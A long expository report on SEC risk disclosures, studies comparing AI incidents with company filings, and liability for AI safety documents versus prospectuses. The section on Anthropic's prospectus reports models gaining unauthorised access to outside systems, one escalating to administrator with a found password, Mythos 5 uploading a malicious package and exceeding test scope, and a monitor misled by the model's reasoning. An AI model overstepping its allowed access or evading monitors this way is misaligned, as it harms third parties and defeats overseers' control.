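A company can easily replace a word that appears on a public list. But naming the customer that buys 48% of its bread gives competitors useful information, and inventing such a customer could lead to a lawsuit. A specificity score is therefore harder to raise dishonestly than a tone score, although a company can still pad its report with harmless names and dates. Scores that require outside confirmation are even harder to raise dishonestly. If a company falsely claims that an independent laboratory tested its ovens,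 the laboratory can contradict it.

Keeping selection criteria secret slows adaptation but may not prevent it. The SEC keeps its criteria confidential, but the accounting firm's database shows that advisers can learn from its comment letters. A regulator can respond by changing its criteria or reviewing some companies at random.

Someone also has to notice when a measure has stopped working. Li, No and Wang could do so because some companies later reported breaches, and Cao and colleagues could because they had a publication date and a second word list for comparison. A regulator with neither an outcome nor a comparison would see only that more companies were giving the right warnings in the right tone, and might mistake this for progress.

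### Attempts to shorten risk factors

In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage long risk sections. Its amendments require companies to add a summary of up to two pages if the section runs to more than 15, and to put risks that could apply to any company at the end, under a separate heading. The amendments made long sections slightly more burdensome but didn't reduce their legal benefits.

Risk factor sections among S&P 500 companies grew from an average of just over 12 pages in 2020 to nearly 14 in 2024, according to figures from Deloitte and the University of Southern California in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026). *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023) reports that growth at 440 of these companies had levelled off by the third annual report under the new rule. Atkins acknowledged in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses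 the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* that while some companies cut their sections to fewer than 15 pages, many more kept the long version and added a summary. No group of companies was exempt from the rule, so nobody can say how long the sections would have become without it, especially as the pandemic and new cyber threats gave companies real risks to add.

The SEC began a wider review of its disclosure rules on 13 January 2026 and took comments until 13 April, according to Jones Day's *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul* (2026). In a speech on 17 February, Atkins recalled voting for the 2005 rule as a commissioner and expecting two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". He said the result was "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". He offered two ideas, and the choice between them depends on what risk factors are for.

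If risk factors are meant to inform investors, the SEC or the company could publish a separate list of risks common to most businesses, such as natural disasters, geopolitical events and changes in the law. Companies would refer to the list and write only about their own particular risks. If risk factors are mainly a defence against lawsuits, the SEC could create a safe harbour. Leaving out the effects of publicised events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies would then no longer count as a material omission under some or all of the anti-fraud rules.

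Companies mostly want legal protection. Eric Juergens, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, told Bloomberg Government that risk factors are "like a free insurance policy", because investors cannot easily sue over a danger the company warned them about. The US Chamber of Commerce supported a safe harbour for events that affect most companies. Nasdaq asked the SEC to state that risk factors are only about the future, which would make it harder to sue a company for describing something that had already happened as a possibility. Jones Day, another law firm, proposed treating a company's choice of risks as an opinion, so that investors would have to show that managers did not believe it or had left out facts.

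Investors replied that the threat of lawsuits makes disclosures trustworthy. The New York City Comptroller's Office wrote that "liability drives reliability." CalPERS, the California pension fund, agreed with companies that defensive boilerplate is useless to investors but opposed replacing company-specific text with a shared list. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, said that when a war or a flood threatens many companies, investors most need to know how exposed each one is and what it plans to do, which a shared list would leave out.

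Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault, lawyers who represent investors, argue against the safe harbour in *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling* (2026). They point to Facebook, which warned that misuse of its data could harm its business when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused the data. Facebook paid $100 million to settle with the SEC in 2019. They ask whether a data breach would now count as a risk that every company shares. Atkins's wording refers to publicised events that affect most companies, so it probably would not have covered a misuse specific to Facebook. But Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* notes that courts would have to decide what is reasonably likely to affect most companies, and they might disagree.

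The safe harbour would weaken one incentive that Cazier and colleagues identified: companies list every conceivable event because judges most often reject risk factors for leaving something out. It would not change the apparent advantage of being vague about the risks that remain. A shared list would do even less about either incentive, since a cautious lawyer could refer to the list and still repeat its contents. The list would also complicate research, because if companies did move their generic warnings to it, boilerplate scores would fall across the market in a single year even if no company had told investors anything new.

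The SEC does not appear to have followed with a formal proposal on risk factors by early December 2026. It had scheduled a proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices" for October, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). In *Back to School Edition*, Lynn (2026) took this to be the wider review and called the date very ambitious. On 13 November the SEC proposed an overhaul of another part of the same rules, but it concerns executives' pay (WilmerHale, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements*, 2026). Lynn had expected that even an autumn proposal would not change what companies disclose before mid-2027, so most companies will write their next annual report under the 2020 rule.

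## Checking AI risk disclosures against recorded AI incidents

A company that lists every conceivable risk should rarely cause a harm it has not warned about. Public databases of AI incidents, compiled largely from news reports, let researchers test this for AI. In 2026 two teams compared such databases with SEC filings. One found filings that warned of that type of harm for about half of the incidents, and the other found almost no filings that mentioned the incidents themselves.

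### How AI entered the risk factors

In the keyword counts by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues described earlier, the share of companies warning about AI risk rose from 4% for 2020 to about 6% for 2022, then to 43% for 2024. About 91% of the matches were in the risk factors or the description of the business, so they compared those two sections. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not as part of their business, while 7% did the reverse. Some of the 26% may have worried about criminals or competitors using AI, and others may have added a warning because their peers had.

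The researchers hand-labelled 444 sentences from the ten largest American technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk but not as part of their business. Legal and competitive risks came up most often. Many disclosures were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk.

AI warnings are now routine among the largest companies. The Autonomy Institute's *Their capital at risk* (2025) reports that 380 companies in the S&P 500 added or expanded a warning about AI in the year to July 2025. The Autonomy Institute also found that these companies rarely mentioned risks to jobs, although these are a prominent public concern. That omission makes sense if companies write about what AI could cost their investors, but a count of warnings cannot show whether companies leave out harms that actually happen.

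### Matching incidents to warnings

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined in *Whose Risks Count?* whether companies had warned of a type of harm before their AI systems were involved in it. They used three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor of news reports. After removing duplicates and news reports that described no actual harm from AI, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026.

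Only 2,230 of these incidents involved an AI system provided or used by a company that files with the SEC. In 1,901 of them, a company involved had an annual report in force before the incident and filed another annual or quarterly report afterwards. The researchers also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies.

To compare incidents with warnings, they sorted both into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 74 earlier lists of AI risks. They assigned each incident one type, such as "false or misleading information", but could assign several to a passage in a filing, because companies often list many risks in one sentence. Of the 7,495 passages about AI in the risk factors, 2,367 described a harm that AI could cause or had caused. The rest treated AI only as a business matter, such as a source of competition.

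Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, assigned the labels and had to support each one with an exact quotation. To check its work, a person labelled 100 incidents and 100 filing passages. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of labels on which the coders agree, and e is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 25% by chance, kappa is 0.69/0.75 = 0.92. Kappa between the model and the human coder was 0.92 on incidents and 0.89 on filing passages, which is high for this kind of work. But the 100 incidents compared were only about 1% of the total. A second language model re-labelled larger samples, and agreed with the first less often on which organisation had used the system than on the type of risk. Both models came from the same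 developer, so they may share some mistakes.

For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had already warned of the same type of risk in its latest annual report or any quarterly report since. They then checked whether the company warned of that risk in its next annual or quarterly report, or reported the incident itself, for example on Form 8-K. The two checks give four possible outcomes.

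| Outcome | Disclosed before the incident | Disclosed afterwards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how the method works. In November 2024 a graduate student asked Google's Gemini chatbot about the challenges facing ageing adults. Gemini called the student a burden on society and wrote "Please die." In its January 2024 annual report, Alphabet had warned that its AI efforts could lead to "harmful content", along with inaccuracies, discrimination and several other problems. It kept that phrase in its next report and added violations of publicity rights to the list. The incident therefore counts as covered, although the later report did not mention Gemini's message.

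In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Neither annual report warned of this type of harm, so the incident counts as missed. The drop in traffic had no obvious cost for Alphabet's shareholders.

The 50% of incidents counted as missed is a low estimate of how many lacked a useful warning, because many covered incidents had no specific match. Two language models separately reread 94 covered incidents, and each classified the matched passage as describing the harm in 89 of them. The first model classified 43 of those 89 matches as general statements about the company's AI or as statements about another system, which left 46 specific matches. Tesla accounted for 26 of these because its risk factors describe crashes involving its driver-assistance system. Only five of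 the 27 Alphabet incidents had a specific match.

### Which harms companies leave out

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call system failures, in which an AI system gives false information, malfunctions or comes under attack. They did so for 2% of the 169 incidents classed as "social system harms". This category covers three of the 24 risk types: damage to the shared information environment, large-scale disinformation or surveillance, and the concentration of power. It does not include every incident that harmed society. Companies did not disclose the relevant risk for 78% of all incidents in which society at large was the main victim.

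The size of this gap depends on how closely a warning has to match the harm. The researchers repeated the comparison using the repository's seven broad risk domains, and then again counting any warning about AI harm as a match.

| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24 types) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same broad domain (7 domains) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
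| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The broad domains combine different risks, such as a chatbot's factual errors and damage to the whole information environment. The researchers reasonably object that a warning about the first should not count as a warning about the second. But the 2% figure depends on that distinction, whereas the finding that companies cover social harms less often holds under all three definitions.

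The gap could also arise by chance if companies list a few risks without regard to their own exposure. The researchers tested this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. For example, a company that warns only about false information might have two incidents of that type and two of disinformation. Its warnings cover both false information incidents and neither disinformation incident. After random shuffling, the warnings still cover two of the four incidents, but on average one from each original pair.

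Across 1,000 shuffles of the real data, an average of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms had a prior warning. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. Chance cannot explain why companies so rarely warn of social system harms. The test is less informative about system failures, where the difference is only eight percentage points. The gap may be small partly because shuffling changes little at a company whose incidents are nearly all alike, as Tesla's probably are.

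The gap also appears within single companies, so differences between companies do not explain it either. Alphabet had warned beforehand of the relevant risk for 66% of its system failures and Microsoft for 60%, but neither had done so for any of its social system harms. The results as a whole, however, mostly describe a few large companies, because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents.

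The sample also excludes companies that did not file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The databases depend on news coverage, so they miss failures that a company notices and fixes privately. Researchers cannot assume that the 50% figure applies to those failures or to developers outside the sample.

### Why companies now miss fewer incidents

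Companies missed 68% of incidents in 2022 but only 26% by early 2026. The number they missed stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter, while the number of incidents of types they disclosed rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026.

Companies seem to have added these warnings mainly because of the general excitement about AI rather than their own failures. The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, and 94% of them came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. More than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at that company.

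Adding a list like Alphabet's can therefore cause many later incidents to be counted as covered rather than missed, without telling investors much about any of them. Cybersecurity warnings similarly became a weaker sign of exposure once most companies gave them. Even with the longer lists, companies have missed 96% of social system harms since 2024.

Companies rarely added relevant information to their warnings after an incident. In 45% of the 845 covered cases, they left the relevant passage unchanged, and in another 44% they changed it without adding anything about that type of risk. They added information about the type of risk in 8% of cases, and about the particular technology, product or harm in 2.7%. In the remaining 1.2%, the company reported the incident itself. An unchanged warning may still be accurate, but readers cannot tell from it whether the harm has happened.

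Even small changes in wording can be hard to interpret. In its January 2026 annual report, Meta wrote that its AI initiatives "may introduce" new security risks. On 17 April, hackers began tricking Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. In a quarterly report filed on 30 April, Meta changed "may introduce" to "have introduced" and added a reference to users of AI agents, but did not mention the attack. The researchers classified the revision as unspecific. That fits their definition, but a careful reader would still want to notice the change from a possible risk to an actual one. The passage does not show whether the attack prompted the revision.

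### Why the second study found so few disclosures

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, linked 307 of the AI Incident Database's incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 American listed companies. For each incident, they searched the company's 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K filings over the following 12 months for any mention of the event or a resulting lawsuit or investigation.

The researchers found four incidents (1.3%) that a filing specifically identified. For three more, a filing reported a related legal consequence but did not clearly describe the incident. A second coder classified all three differently, so the researchers treat the total of seven (2.3%) as an upper bound. For another 278 incidents, they found only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and that language matched both in only 84 cases.

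The results appear to conflict because the two studies define "disclosed" differently. Allmendinger and colleagues count the Gemini incident as covered because Alphabet had warned of "harmful content". Under the second study's rules, that phrase would count as general language, and only a filing that described the student's conversation would count as specific. The results are close when only companies' reports of the incident itself are compared.

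| | Allmendinger and colleagues | Chincholikar and Chawla |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents compared with filings | 1,901 | 307 |
| Broadest count of related disclosure | 944 (50%), same risk type by the next report | 285 (93%), at least general language on the technology or harm |
| Company reported the incident | 33 (1.7%) | 4 (1.3%), or at most 7 (2.3%) |

The second study's broadest count is higher because a passage only had to match the incident's technology or its harm, whereas the first study required an AI risk of the same type.

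Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether their keyword search had missed any disclosures by reading every relevant filing for 40 incidents where they had found no specific disclosure. They found no new disclosures. This result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%, or around 20 missed disclosures among the 300 incidents they had classed as undisclosed. But such a large error seems unlikely, since the other study reached a similar figure by a different method.

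The incidents that appeared in filings mostly had financial or legal consequences. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed its business of buying and selling homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million in restructuring costs at its driverless-car company, Cruise, which had suspended operations. No filing specifically mentioned any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content, or any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI, or reported a legal consequence of one.

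Companies might also be more likely to disclose incidents that severely harm people, but these data are too limited to tell. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 least serious ones. With so few disclosures, the researchers would probably have missed even a threefold difference in disclosure rates between the two groups.

### What share prices can show

Investors may still learn something from general warnings. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company has already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already allowed for the possibility. Or it may be that companies with long lists of AI risks tend to be large, so a single incident matters less to their value. Comparing incidents of similar size at the same company, with and without a prior warning,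 would help separate the two explanations.

Share prices can also show whether incidents matter to investors. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) examined five American companies and found an average short-term abnormal return of −21%. With so few companies, one or two very large losses could account for most of that average. Other financial companies lost an average of 0.13% over three days.

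### Whose harm should count

Securities law uses financial materiality, which requires a company to disclose risks that matter to investors. Under an alternative, impact materiality, a company would also disclose harm to other people, even if that harm never costs the company anything. The European Union requires both for sustainability reports, an approach known as double materiality.

Allmendinger and colleagues argue for double materiality because harms tend to appear in filings only when somebody can impose a financial cost on the company. A person whose data leaks can complain, sue or stop using the service. When disinformation spreads or a search engine weakens independent news outlets, the harm falls on the public, and few people have a claim of their own, so the company may never face a cost it would have to disclose. Disclosure can also change behaviour. The researchers cite evidence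 that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings.

Their results partly support this explanation. Companies disclosed discrimination and privacy risks more often than social harms, though for fewer than half of the incidents. Fraud fits the explanation less well. The researchers expected it to threaten the companies financially, yet 42% of fraud incidents were missed. They suggest that the victims bear most of the losses and that American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. That is plausible, but they did not measure what any of the incidents cost the companies, so some missed incidents may have been financially important.

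The main objection to this comparison is that SEC filings exist to inform investors. In December 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident did not warn of any harm from AI. The accident was serious for the workers, but an investor could reasonably have considered it unimportant to a company of Amazon's size. A company that leaves such a risk out of its filings has therefore not necessarily broken any rule. Both research teams accept this, and neither claims to have found a legal violation.

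The objection is sound as a reading of current law, so the 50% missed is not a failure rate for SEC disclosure. It does not settle whether the public should learn about these harms in some other way. One option, as in the mining example, is a specific duty to report safety records, which would leave the meaning of "material" unchanged. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues propose in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K, but only those with a material impact. That rule would probably still leave out the case of the Turkish news outlets.

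Larger fines could also bring more harms into filings. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that British law allows fines of up to 10% of an online service's worldwide revenue. A credible threat of a fine that large would matter to investors, so companies would have to disclose it under the existing rules. However, an authority has to learn about a harm before it can impose a fine, and a company's filings may not reveal the harm.

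Double materiality would not guarantee useful detail either. The European sustainability standards cover ten topics, none specifically about AI. Alphabet already warned in its January 2024 report that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society". If a sentence like that were enough, the company could meet the requirement without mentioning its search engine's effects on newspapers in Turkey.

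## Liability, audits and enforcement behind the two kinds of document

Alphabet could safely warn that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", because nobody could prove the sentence false. A more exact statement is riskier, because if an annual report is untrue on an important point, the SEC can fine the company, shareholders can sue it and executives can go to prison. Even one changed word in a 10-K can therefore be informative, since it may mean that somebody no longer wanted to sign the old wording. AI safety documents are subject to much less liability, auditing and enforcement, although the gap narrowed in 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine developers and Anthropic became a listed company.

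### Who answers for a 10-K

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must each certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading. The certification covers the risk factors as well as the accounts. A second certificate carries criminal penalties of up to ten years in prison for an executive who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the legal requirements, or twenty if the false certification is wilful. Many executives protect themselves by first asking the managers who supplied each part of the report to sign for that part.

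The two executives also certify that the company has procedures for passing important information to the people who decide what to disclose. In 2021 the SEC fined First American, a title insurer, about $488,000 for lacking such procedures, and it did not have to show that anyone had lied. A journalist had told the company that its website exposed customers' documents. The company then issued public statements before its senior executives learned that its security staff had found the flaw months earlier.

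Outside auditors test the accounts in the report and, at larger companies, the internal controls behind them. They must read the rest and consider whether it contradicts the accounts, but they need not establish whether it is true. If the bakery chain from earlier sections writes that all its ovens have passed a safety inspection, its auditor has no duty to ask for the certificates. Most of the text that researchers have scored for boilerplate, specificity and change is unaudited in this sense, and companies keep it honest mainly because they could face enforcement or lawsuits.

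Shareholders who sue for fraud must prove that the defendant made a false or misleading statement of material fact, did so intentionally or recklessly, and caused them a loss through their reliance on it. Suppose a company's shares fall from $20 to $15 when investors learn that a statement was false. Someone who bought 1,000 shares between the statement and that discovery can claim up to about $5,000. At a large company, the claims of all such buyers can total hundreds of millions of dollars.

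Companies' warnings help them to use the safe harbour for forecasts, but it does not protect statements about the present or the past. It can cover "we expect sales to grow by 10%", but not "our largest customer has renewed its contract". It also does not apply to a company's first sale of shares to the public.

### Risks that had already happened

Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that its data could be misused, although the company had known about Cambridge Analytica since 2015. The SEC brought a case against Facebook, and its shareholders also sued. Facebook argued that readers understand risk factors to be about the future, and that the misuse had not yet hurt its business when it filed the report. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the shareholders' suit go ahead because Facebook had presented improper access to data as only a possibility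 after it had occurred. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 and then dismissed it without a decision. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

Shareholders sued Alphabet over risk disclosures it had left unchanged. In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention and comparisons with Cambridge Analytica. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet referred readers to the risk factors in its annual report and said these had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October. The Ninth Circuit revived the shareholders' suit in 2021, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle it.

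Comparing Alphabet's filings could not have revealed the problem, because the alleged falsehood lay in leaving the text unchanged. Software that detects rewritten passages will flag companies that update their warnings when something goes wrong, but it will miss those that keep the old wording, which may be the worse offenders. Finding them requires outside knowledge of what happened.

Courts also disagree about how far this liability extends. In a 2015 case against Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, the Sixth Circuit held that risk factors concern the future and are unlikely to mislead anyone about the present. In a 2024 case against Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court ruled that shareholders cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes the company's other statements misleading. A company that never mentions a type of AI harm may therefore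 face less risk of a private suit than one that describes the harm as hypothetical after it has happened, although the SEC can still act against the omission.

### What stands behind a safety document

California's SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large ones from making misleading statements about compliance with their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks either ban or fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its framework. The penalty clause does not name smaller developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

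Penalties for breaking a framework give a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, the same reason lawyers have when they draft risk factors. A promise to "pause training if the model scores above 40% on test X" is much easier to enforce than a promise to "take appropriate measures."

The European Commission's powers are stronger. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If Anthropic kept up its third-quarter revenue for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion. New York's penalties will be closer to California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for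 later ones.

| | Form 10-K | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal certificate | Chief executive and chief financial officer | None | None |
| Outside check | Audit of the accounts, but not of most text | None required; developers describe any they commission | The Commission can test the model |
| Who can take action | SEC, prosecutors and shareholders | State attorney general | European Commission |
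| Most the company can pay | No fixed ceiling on shareholders' total damages | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Room for honest error | Fraud suits require intent or recklessness; safe harbour for forecasts | Reasonable statements made in good faith | Fines require intent or negligence |

Regulators can penalize a false statement only if someone discovers it, so employees who report matter under every regime. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, but it protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of law. The EU's Whistleblower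 Directive covers breaches of the AI Act.

Outside evaluators are the nearest equivalent of auditors, but they depend far more on the company's consent. A listed company cannot file its annual accounts without an auditor's signed opinion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic, by contrast, could veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR kept its conclusions. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call the review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report.

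A veto distorts the public record even if a company never admits to using it, because readers see only the reviews that the company allowed. Anthropic gave up part of this control in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to its employees' and that it could require narrow redactions to their reports but not veto them. These terms are still a company's choice, whereas the law sets an auditor's duties and a separate public board inspects the auditor's work.

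### Anthropic's prospectus and its safety documents

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026. It filed the public version on 26 October and listed its shares in November, so the same company's account of the same models came under both regimes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

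Liability for a prospectus is stricter than for a 10-K. Investors who bought shares in the offering need not prove intent. If a material statement was false or a required one was missing, the company has very few defences, and its directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too unless they investigated with reasonable care. The company also lacks the statutory safe harbour for its forecasts. The company, directors and banks therefore all have reason to add warnings. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in that of its rival SpaceX.

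Much of the section is unusually direct about past failures. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the admission that Anthropic's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which avoids the problem in the Facebook case. Anthropic also warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Read alone, that passage looks hypothetical, although Anthropic's models had already attacked real systems without anyone's approval, but the prospectus also reports those attacks. A program that classified each sentence separately might flag the passage as misleading, while a judge would read it with the rest of the prospectus.

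The attacks allow the closest comparison. According to Mills's (2026) summary of the prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and one used a password it had found to become an administrator and reach an individual's personal information. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

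Anthropic had published the same finding in September in an assessment of the incidents, but with much context that makes it less reassuring. It called the incidents serious and the models' behaviour misaligned, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Checks before the models' release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One new type of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation.

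The assessment also corrected an earlier one. In July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Securities law makes a correction like this expensive, because shareholders who sue can cite it as proof that the first version was wrong. A company that feared such suits might have waited until it was certain, or published less.

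In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a further incident, in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared three days before the prospectus. The September assessment did not cover this incident. Mythos 5 was already one of the four models, so the count of models is the same whether or not it includes the British tests.

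In these examples, a specialist can learn more from the safety documents, even though the penalties behind them are smaller. Liability is evidently not the only thing that produces detail. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders could check its interpretation, and it had agreed to an investigation by METR with access to staff and records. Both steps make a false account easier to expose, but they were voluntary, and a developer with more to hide could have skipped them.

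The prospectus adds information that safety documents seldom contain. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and perform some of its safety research, and that misaligned behaviour there "could undermine that work". Under SB 53, developers send the state confidential assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the prospectus gives the public at least a general account of a related danger.

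Commentators disagree about how frank the prospectus is. Mills considers Anthropic the first company in modern history to give investors such existential warnings. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence that ABC News quotes supports Mowshowitz's reading. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", which reports that people are worried without committing Anthropic to a view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more definite elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

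OpenAI has also begun the IPO process. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported the filing in June, but the company does not appear to have published a prospectus by early December. Until it does, outsiders cannot make the same comparison for OpenAI.

### Exaggerated claims about AI

The SEC has so far pursued AI companies mainly for overstating what their products do, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had not used AI as they claimed. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that had said its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders. People had stepped in on the vast majority of orders. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app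 that had raised over $42 million, alleging that contractors in the Philippines completed purchases that Nate attributed to AI. Nate was private, but the anti-fraud rules also cover unlisted companies that sell shares to investors.

Private suits have also increased. Strauss and colleagues cite counts of 7 securities class actions over AI claims in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025.

These cases were relatively easy to prove because investigators could count the orders or purchases that people had handled. Investigators have no similar count for checking a claim that a model is "unlikely to cause catastrophic harm". The SEC does not appear to have brought a case over a frontier developer's safety claims.

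The SEC's current interest is also mainly financial. On 30 October 2026, four days after Anthropic's filing, its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reports the remark in the context of investors' fears of an AI bubble and of circular deals, in which companies finance their own customers. Woodcock said that the main concern was accurate disclosure of material information, and that if it was missing, "then enforcement will be present". Such information could include a safety incident, but only one important enough to investors.

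### Proposals to use securities law

Strauss and colleagues model their plan for AI incident reports on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. Companies would report material incidents on Form 8-K and describe in each 10-K how they manage AI risk, with machine-readable tags on the main items. The SEC would first issue guidance with examples of material incidents, such as a model that misprices loans, a long outage or the sudden loss of another company's model on which a product depends. The effect on the business would trigger a report, so a new model would not require one by itself.

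They also suggest signals that should make a company consider filing. An earlier post from the same project, Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), lists sharp rises in harmful outputs, in successful attempts to bypass safeguards and in users' exposure to self-harm content, all of which, according to the post, companies already track. These signals may be the most useful part of the plan for safety, because a rise in bypassed safeguards can show up before anyone is hurt.

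As evidence of a gap, the researchers collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. GPT-5 nano, a small language model, rated 67% of the 7,440 filings with enough text as positive, 18% as negative and 15% as neutral. Most of the filings concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals. These results could mean that companies announce good news and keep quiet about bad, or that good news about AI was more common in this period. The study of individual incidents in the previous section is stronger evidence, because it found that companies almost never reported the incidents.

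The cybersecurity rule is also an imperfect model. Strauss and colleagues write that it seems to have made reports more timely and easier to compare. Yet within months, several companies had used the new 8-K item to report attacks they had not judged material, apparently as a precaution. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's filing-review division asked them to put such reports under a different item so that investors would not mistake the attacks for material ones.

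Many AI harms would fall outside the proposal, as with the Turkish news outlets. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues for a second kind of prospectus about risks to everyone else. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation only partly addresses this concern. The company must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects, but only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

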